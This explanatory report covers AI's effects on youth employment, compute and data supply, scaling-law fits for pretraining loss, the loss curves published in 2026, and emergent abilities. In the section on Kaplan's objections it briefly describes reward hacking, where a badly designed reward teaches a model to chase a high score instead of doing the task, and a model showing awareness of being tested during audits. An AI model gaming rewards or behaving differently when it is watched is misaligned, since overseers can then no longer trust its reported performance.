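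The case is an imperfect test because the capability came more slowly than Hinton expected. By 2025 regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, but many looked for a single condition in a single type of image. An ageing population also needed more scans. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The growth in employment up to 2025 is strong evidence against his timetable, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if software could read every kind of scan, write the report and discuss it with the surgeon.

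### Young workers since ChatGPT

Economists can now look for effects of AI on employment directly. The largest of three recent studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the American payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work a language model could do or speed up.

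They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of the exposed young workers was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

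This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Mass layoffs would have raised departures from the most exposed occupations, but departures there dropped by no less than they did where exposure was lowest.

The study also offers a rough test of Evans's distinction. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people commonly used Claude to do tasks for them, and the effect was smaller for older workers. Where people mostly used Claude as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from textbooks than knowledge gained through practice. A junior programmer's job may therefore resemble the attendant's more than a senior programmer's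 does.

The paper does not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and one of its own checks weakens the case that it did. Without any adjustment, employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halved the difference to 9 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, small enough to be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at much of what colleges teach.

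Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for an earlier version of these results. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This makes a temporary pandemic or interest-rate effect less likely, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

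*Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combines French administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. It covers January 2019 to March 2026 and uses a language model to rate each occupation's exposure to AI. After November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists. Yet total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

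These findings are compatible because departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young employees, with 300 joining and 300 leaving each year. If hiring fell by 28% and departures by 23%, 216 would join and 231 would leave, a net loss of only 15 people a year. People already employed would notice little change, but graduates looking for work would find 84 fewer openings.

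Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Its economists used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the jobs where it could more easily replace people. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs also fell, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and firms may have hired too many people then.

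Part of the disagreement comes from the ages of the workers studied. The American gap is concentrated among those aged 22 to 25. For those aged 26 to 30, the corresponding difference in the main sample was about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The Canadian group runs from 15 to 29 and includes teenagers who work in shops and restaurants, so its average could easily hide a problem confined to recent graduates.

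The American 19% and the French 28% also measure different things, because an employment total adds up several years of hiring and departures, while a hiring rate describes one period. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys, which represent the whole American economy but include few young people in any one occupation.

Local conditions also matter. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, points to American tariffs, sharp changes in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic. These shocks could explain the whole decline. But if they hit shops and restaurants hardest, they could instead hide an AI effect in office jobs, because the comparison group would be shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI.

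Company announcements are weak evidence that AI is replacing jobs. DG Trésor notes that employers sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons, and it concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. The American and French results support a narrower forecast for the next year or two. If AI is reducing employment in an occupation, the first sign will probably be fewer openings for beginners.

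### If AI can do nearly everything

In all these precedents, machines did some human tasks and left others to people. When elevators became automatic, attendants could take up other work that machines could not do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that employment continued and wages rose after earlier waves of technology because people can do many kinds of work. An AI system that could do nearly every task would break the pattern, because it could also do the work that displaced people would move into.

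The tax-return example shows how the older pattern weakens. When the software saved 40% of the labour, the accountants kept their hours at an elasticity of about 1.43. If it saves 90%, each return takes one hour and costs $300, so sales must rise tenfold to keep those hours, which requires an elasticity of about 1.9. At 99%, the price is $228, sales must rise a hundredfold, and the required elasticity is about 3.1. The $220 of other costs keeps the price from falling much further, so further labour savings do less to attract customers. If the software saves all the labour, the accountants have no work on these returns, however much sales rise.

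Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect that some paid work will survive even if AI becomes better than people at everything. Under this principle, people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at every task. If computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns the most and pay people to do the rest. But that work may not pay well. If computing power becomes cheap enough, the wage could fall below what a person can live on. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which remained in use through the early railways, and in many places had more work because of them, until engines could do nearly everything horses did.

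People differ from horses in ways that could protect their incomes. They vote, own property and may prefer a human teacher or nurse, and the law can require a human signature. These protections could preserve some jobs however capable AI becomes. It is hard to estimate how many from past automation, because customers and legislators rarely had a choice between a person and an equally capable machine.

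Evans's deck includes an example, outsourcing in the Philippines, where it is still unclear which precedent applies. Outsourcing companies there employ about 2 million people and account for 8% of GDP, and their business depends on doing work for foreign clients at lower wages. Evans asks whether this work is a job or a task. If AI can handle only routine calls and forms, the accountants are a plausible precedent, and cheaper service might even bring in more work. If it can also deal with angry customers, unusual cases and its own mistakes, the attendants are the closer match. A forecaster has to estimate how capable the models will become before choosing between them.

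## Will larger training runs keep lowering a model's error?

Forecasts about jobs depend on how capable models become. Since about 2020, developers have made models more capable largely by scaling, which means training larger models on more text with more compute. How much further scaling will improve models depends on whether developers can get enough compute and data, whether the loss (a measure of the model's error) will keep falling if they do, and whether a lower loss will bring new abilities. Engineers can predict the supply of compute and data fairly well for the next few years. Researchers have a formula that has predicted losses accurately over a wide range, but it contains a number that nobody knows well. Predictions about new abilities have a much weaker basis.

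### Chips, power, text and money

Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030*, a forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned. If that growth continues, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10^29 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications used to measure compute. The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that many. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, runs would reach 10^29 FLOP late in 2028, so growth could slow somewhat and still meet the forecast for 2030.

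Such a run would draw about 10 gigawatts of electricity, which only the largest power stations can generate. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. Nine such sites would provide roughly enough power and cost a little over $300 billion. They could be in different places, because developers have begun to split training between data centres. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that electric power would be the first bottleneck, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

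The supply of chips sets a rough date by which growth in training compute must slow. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year. If the world's total stock of chips grows as fast as sales, the largest run's share of it doubles every year. *AI in 2030* put that share at about 2.5%. Five doublings would bring it to 80%, and a sixth would require more chips than exist. Fivefold growth therefore has to end by the early 2030s unless chip production speeds up.

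Developers could also train for longer on the same chips, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. A competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, can overtake a very long run before it finishes.

The supply of training text is harder to forecast. People have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text, and on current trends frontier runs could use all of it before 2030. Developers can add images and video, or have models write new training material and keep what a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests. Epoch AI expects these sources to be enough, but grants that nobody knows how broad or lasting the benefits of model-written data will be.

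Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 assumes investment of hundreds of billions of dollars in the cluster for the largest training run. Spending has recently grown faster than that forecast requires. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in testimony that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Spending can't keep growing at that pace for long, because tripling every year would bring it to about $4 trillion in 2030. Money is the least certain of the inputs because whether investors provide it depends on what they expect the models to earn.

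For the other inputs, forecasters can draw on ordinary engineering knowledge. A very large data centre usually takes one to three years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, so many of the sites that will train models in 2028 must already be under construction or on order. Someone who extended the trend in 2020 could also have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

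Developers may not carry out a training run even when it is possible, because they have other uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* considered a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Such a run would have needed about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months, tying up around half of OpenAI's supply. Josh You told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments.

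Anthropic has gone further in limiting the compute it uses for single runs. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the training takes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, because methods are improving so quickly. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments and the later stages of training use so much of it. Forecasters therefore have good grounds for estimating the largest possible run in 2030, but they are less able to predict how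 large runs will actually be.

### A formula for the loss

Kaplan also led the research that made loss predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), he and colleagues at OpenAI trained many small models and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as they increased model size, data or compute. For model size, the curve was

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, whatever the starting size. The formula goes to zero for a large enough model, which can't be right, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers noted that the curve had to flatten somewhere, but saw no sign of it in their data.

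Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added the missing floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because some text can't be predicted from what precedes it. Even a perfect model, for example, may be unable to predict the word that follows "the murderer is" in a detective story. The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as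 N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training data, so the formula gives

1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. The team then used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens:

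1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 (after rounding)

Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher on most of the tests that DeepMind gave them.

This result overturned the 2020 paper's advice. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step, because the earlier team had not adjusted its schedule to the length of each run. The 2020 curves fit their data very well, but they led developers to build models that were too large for their datasets.

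### Two fits, two floors

In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the results of most of Hoffmann's training runs from a published chart and fitted the same formula to them. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table compares the two fits at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

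| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.133 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.801 | 1.878 |
| 30 trillion | 600 trillion | 1.1 × 10^29 | 1.731 | 1.835 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

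For a model of 10 billion parameters, well inside the range of the experiments, the two formulas' predicted losses differ by 0.002. At a trillion parameters, the original formula gives a loss of 1.801, which is below the minimum the replication's formula allows for a model of any size. Developers could lower the loss from Chinchilla's level by at most 0.25 under the original formula and 0.16 under the replication's.

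The floors look further apart when expressed as perplexities. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The original floor corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4 and the replication's to 6.2.

The two fits also differ in how much compute an improvement takes. Halving both penalties takes about 91 times as much compute under the original fit, because the developer needs 7.7 times as many parameters and 11.9 times as many tokens. Under the replication, developers have less to gain, but the same halving takes about 49 times as much compute.

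The replication deserves more trust. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the original formula matched Hoffmann's own data poorly and its reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team later found that its fitting program had stopped too early. The mistake stayed in print for two years, partly because it barely changed predictions within the range of the data. Forecasts of the floor, however, depend on the part of the curve that the data constrain least.

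Even a perfect fit would give the floor only for one collection of text, split into tokens in one particular way. Code, for instance, is more predictable than conversation. E also includes any error that shrinks too slowly for the experiments to detect, so a fitted floor may partly reflect the training method. The 10^29 FLOP run in the table needs 600 trillion tokens, which could be more than all existing public text. The formula assumes fresh text of the same quality and has no term for the effect of running out.

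### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described the best-known successful forecast of a model's loss. Researchers trained a series of much smaller models with the same method and fitted the curve

L = aC^b + c

where C is compute, b is negative and c is the floor. None of the models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without looking at its early results, they predicted its final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. When the run ended, the loss was very close to the prediction.

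OpenAI's extrapolation covered a factor of at least 10,000 in compute, while a forecast of the loss in 2030 would need to cover only a factor of 200, from Grok 4 to a run of 10^29 FLOP. But OpenAI kept its method fixed across the series, and no developer will still be using the methods of 2026 in 2030. OpenAI also published its prediction only after it had come true, without the coefficients or the amount of compute, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. This one success is good evidence that a developer can predict the loss of its own next run, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict the loss in 2030.

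Later experiments support this reading. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) compared the training loss curves of models of different sizes. The curves coincided after a simple rescaling, but only when the researchers followed a particular recipe for adjusting the training settings to each model's size. A developer who follows the recipe can spot a faulty run early, because its curve departs from the shared one.

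Training recipes change, and the gains are large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less compute than in 2019 to reach the same performance, so efficiency nearly doubled every year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, millions of times less than a frontier model, so the proportions may differ at full scale. They also measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because loss is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data. Each such improvement changes the constants in the formula, and the formula does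 not predict when researchers will find the next one.

*AI in 2030* found little public evidence that scaling laws were breaking down. Epoch AI thinks the more plausible problem is that each further step needs more money, power and data than the last.

### What theories of scaling derive

A theory that explained the curve might also show how low the loss can go. We know from information theory that there is a limit. A model's average loss equals the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is, plus a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty can't be negative, so no model's average loss can be lower than the entropy. But this result doesn't give the entropy of English or Python.

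Several theories go further and derive how the loss falls as models grow. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, treats training examples as points on a surface with d dimensions, one for each independent way the examples vary. A network with N parameters divides the surface into about N patches and fits a simple function to each. In 12 dimensions, halving the width of the patches requires 2^12, or 4,096, times as many patches. The function's error shrinks with the square of the width, and the loss shrinks with the square of the error, so halving the width cuts the avoidable loss by a factor of 16. In general, the avoidable loss falls as N^(−4/d).

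This explains why error falls smoothly but only with large increases in scale. Using it to predict the exponent requires measuring d, which is also unknown. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12 dimensions, and the 2020 exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues derived a similar curve by supposing that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge, starting with the most useful. If the usefulness of the pieces falls off as a power law, so does the loss that remains after the model has learned the first n of them. A model soon learns that a capital letter usually follows a full stop, but the thousandth or millionth piece improves the prediction of very few tokens. The power law in usefulness is an assumption, so the theory can't show whether it continues beyond what today's models have learned.

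*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's loss falls quickly at the start of training, but that this decline abruptly slows while training is still at an early stage. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it. The paper attributes the slowdown to what it calls zero-sum learning, in which parameter changes that improve predictions on some examples worsen them on others. If this explanation is right, a training method that reduced this conflict might lower the loss without a larger model, and today's fitted curves would be too pessimistic.

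None of these theories predicts the value of the floor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to measure it in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage, and he put the entropy of English between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If a token averages four characters, Hoffmann's floor is about 0.61 bits per character and the replication's is about 0.66. Both fall within Shannon's range, which is far too wide to help choose between them.

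### The loss curves of 2026

For years, AI companies kept the losses of their leading models secret, so outsiders could not check whether those losses were still falling. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted AI companies to adopt common limits on loss, and to hold off crossing each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

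OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speed-up as roughly four- to tenfold. Someone who had extended the old line from February to November would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the new line gives about 0.12.

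The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that developers could still get better results from pretraining. The figures rule out a plateau at OpenAI as of late 2026. They are less useful for predicting 2027, because the break has at least two plausible explanations that lead to different predictions.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) says in *gw's Shortform* that the company struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. If this explanation is right, the steep part of the curve should end when OpenAI has used up its backlog. The other explanation is that research itself has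 become faster, in which case the steep part could continue or get steeper. A scaling law is consistent with both explanations, because it relates loss to compute and data and does not predict when a company will use them.

Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o, and that the published curve may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits its code sample is small.

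Anthropic answered with its own curve on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published losses from Claude 1 onwards. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 took from his charts:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
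| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These losses are far below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 only because Anthropic used different text and units. For the same reason, readers can compare only the shape of Anthropic's curve with OpenAI's, not the losses themselves. OpenAI's losses run from about 0.90 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

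The decline in loss has accelerated less at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among released models, it fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 in the autumn, or between 0.02 and 0.03 a year, which is only somewhat faster. Across three unreleased models from August, September and November, it fell from 0.238 to 0.225, or about 0.052 a year. The acceleration is clearer in the unreleased models, but that evidence comes from only three models over a single quarter.

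Neither curve shows how much improvement remains. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself named the unknown floor, the loss of a perfect predictor, as a difficulty with his proposal. OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.172 since GPT-4o. If the floor for its code were 0.70, that drop would be 84% of the distance from GPT-4o to a perfect predictor. If the floor were 0.30, it would be 28%. Both floors are hypothetical, but nothing OpenAI has published rules out either.

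### Kaplan's objections to the measure

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he distrusts it as the basis for a limit, for three reasons.

Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and a program or another model grades the results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it also scored lower (137 against 149) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss is a rough guide to its minimum capabilities but not its maximum.

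He also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of graded environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

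His remaining objection is that companies could easily make their losses look worse than they are. A developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, or neglect the format of the test data, and then recover the lost performance during reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly. OpenAI and Anthropic have no strong reason to distort their figures now, but they would as soon as a limit took effect. Forecasters who extended the published curves after that could mistake deliberately poor scores for a plateau.

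## Will lower error bring new abilities?

A developer can predict a new model's loss fairly well before training starts, but customers pay for what the model can do. Models with a lower loss have usually been more capable. Still, a forecaster cannot use the predicted loss to work out which tasks the next model will manage, because the loss formula has no term for any particular ability.

New abilities are hard to predict from the loss partly because the loss is an average over every token in a test text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a new model cuts the loss on those tokens from 2.3 to 0.05. The probability it gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 95%, so it has gone from guessing digits to doing arithmetic. But the average loss falls by only about 0.0002, and slightly better predictions of where commas go could produce the same fall.

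### Sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collects dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at about 10^23 FLOP, so a forecaster who applied GPT-3's threshold to LaMDA would have been wrong by a factor of about five.

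The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is another case where experts misread a flat curve. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers reasonably suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance, so more scale was enough.

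### All-or-nothing scores

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a task has several steps and a model must get all of them right, then roughly

chance of completing the task = (accuracy per step)^(number of steps)

The table applies this to tasks of ten and 50 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Ten-step tasks completed | 50-step tasks completed |
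|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 61% |

As accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, the average number of correct steps in a ten-step task rises only from 8 to 9.5, but the share of tasks completed rises from 11% to 60%. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with 50% accuracy per step completes about one ten-step task in 1,000, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 tasks.

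Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when every digit had to be right, but the improvement was smooth when the team counted wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The team also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives one point if the model ranks the right option first and zero otherwise, so a small change in probability can change the score from zero to one. Some of LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the team used the Brier score instead.

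This is strong evidence that the underlying improvement is often gradual, though it helps less with forecasting. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved while the scores were still near chance, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues said that they had not ruled out real emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the same.

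The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters to users, since a program with one wrong line may not run. This score magnifies small errors in a forecast. If a forecaster correctly expects next year's model to get between 93% and 97% of steps right, the model will complete between 48% and 74% of ten-step tasks, and between 3% and 22% of 50-step tasks.

Some jumps remain even with gradual scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. The researchers trained them to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, models that had learned to add longer numbers and models that had not, even under a continuous measure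 of error. As models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

If 30% of runs at one size learn a skill and 70% do at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a sudden jump and a 9% chance of seeing the smaller model succeed and the larger one fail. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split between runs that learned a task and runs that didn't when they partly reset and retrained an existing language model with 500 million parameters, while a version three times as large learned the task every time. Nobody can afford to repeat a frontier run hundreds of times, so it is unclear how much luck affects the largest models. Where luck matters, a forecaster can give only a probability that the next model will have the skill.

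### Predicting test scores from scale

Researchers disagree about how predictable test scores are, largely because some attempt harder predictions than others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse.

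Small changes in the experiment could alter the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text could change which of two training datasets looked better.

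Researchers at Apple got much better results under narrower conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs and fitted scores on 12 benchmarks directly to compute:

−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. A and α differ between benchmarks. If α were 0.2, a model that scored 50% would score 65% with ten times as much compute and 76% with a hundred times as much. The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was two percentage points, and the largest error, on school mathematics problems, was under six.

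The formula was fitted with the recipe held fixed, using only scores at least five points above chance. It therefore works for tasks that models have begun to master, but it can't predict when a model will first succeed at a task. The range is also short compared with the 200-fold growth from Grok 4 that may be possible by 2030.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual method of predicting a model's task scores from its loss, using 66 tasks. Even when given the model's true future loss, the method was off by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Its error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on runs similar to those used for fitting. A small neural network trained to predict the scores from each model's early results and its predictions for individual tokens reduced the average error to 2.0 points. This suggests that the average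 loss leaves out useful information, as we would expect from the arithmetic example.

Loss can still be a good guide to ability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research showing that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports similarly that models of several sizes and training strategies all fell on one curve relating loss to test performance. On the harder tests, including mathematics and programming, the models were too weak to score much above chance, so the researchers measured how well each model predicted a correct answer that they supplied, which is easier than producing one.

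The relation weakens among finished products from different companies. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. When they ranked the models by loss on ordinary web text, the correlation with the models' ranking on the tests was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. When they instead combined several measures of how well each model predicted worked solutions to the problems, the correlation rose to 0.81. A developer can use this method to choose between existing models, but it requires a model to test, so it is little help in predicting the abilities of models that nobody has trained.

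The finding about equal perplexity has the same limit. Even if two models with the same loss have the same abilities, we can't infer from this what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has reached yet.

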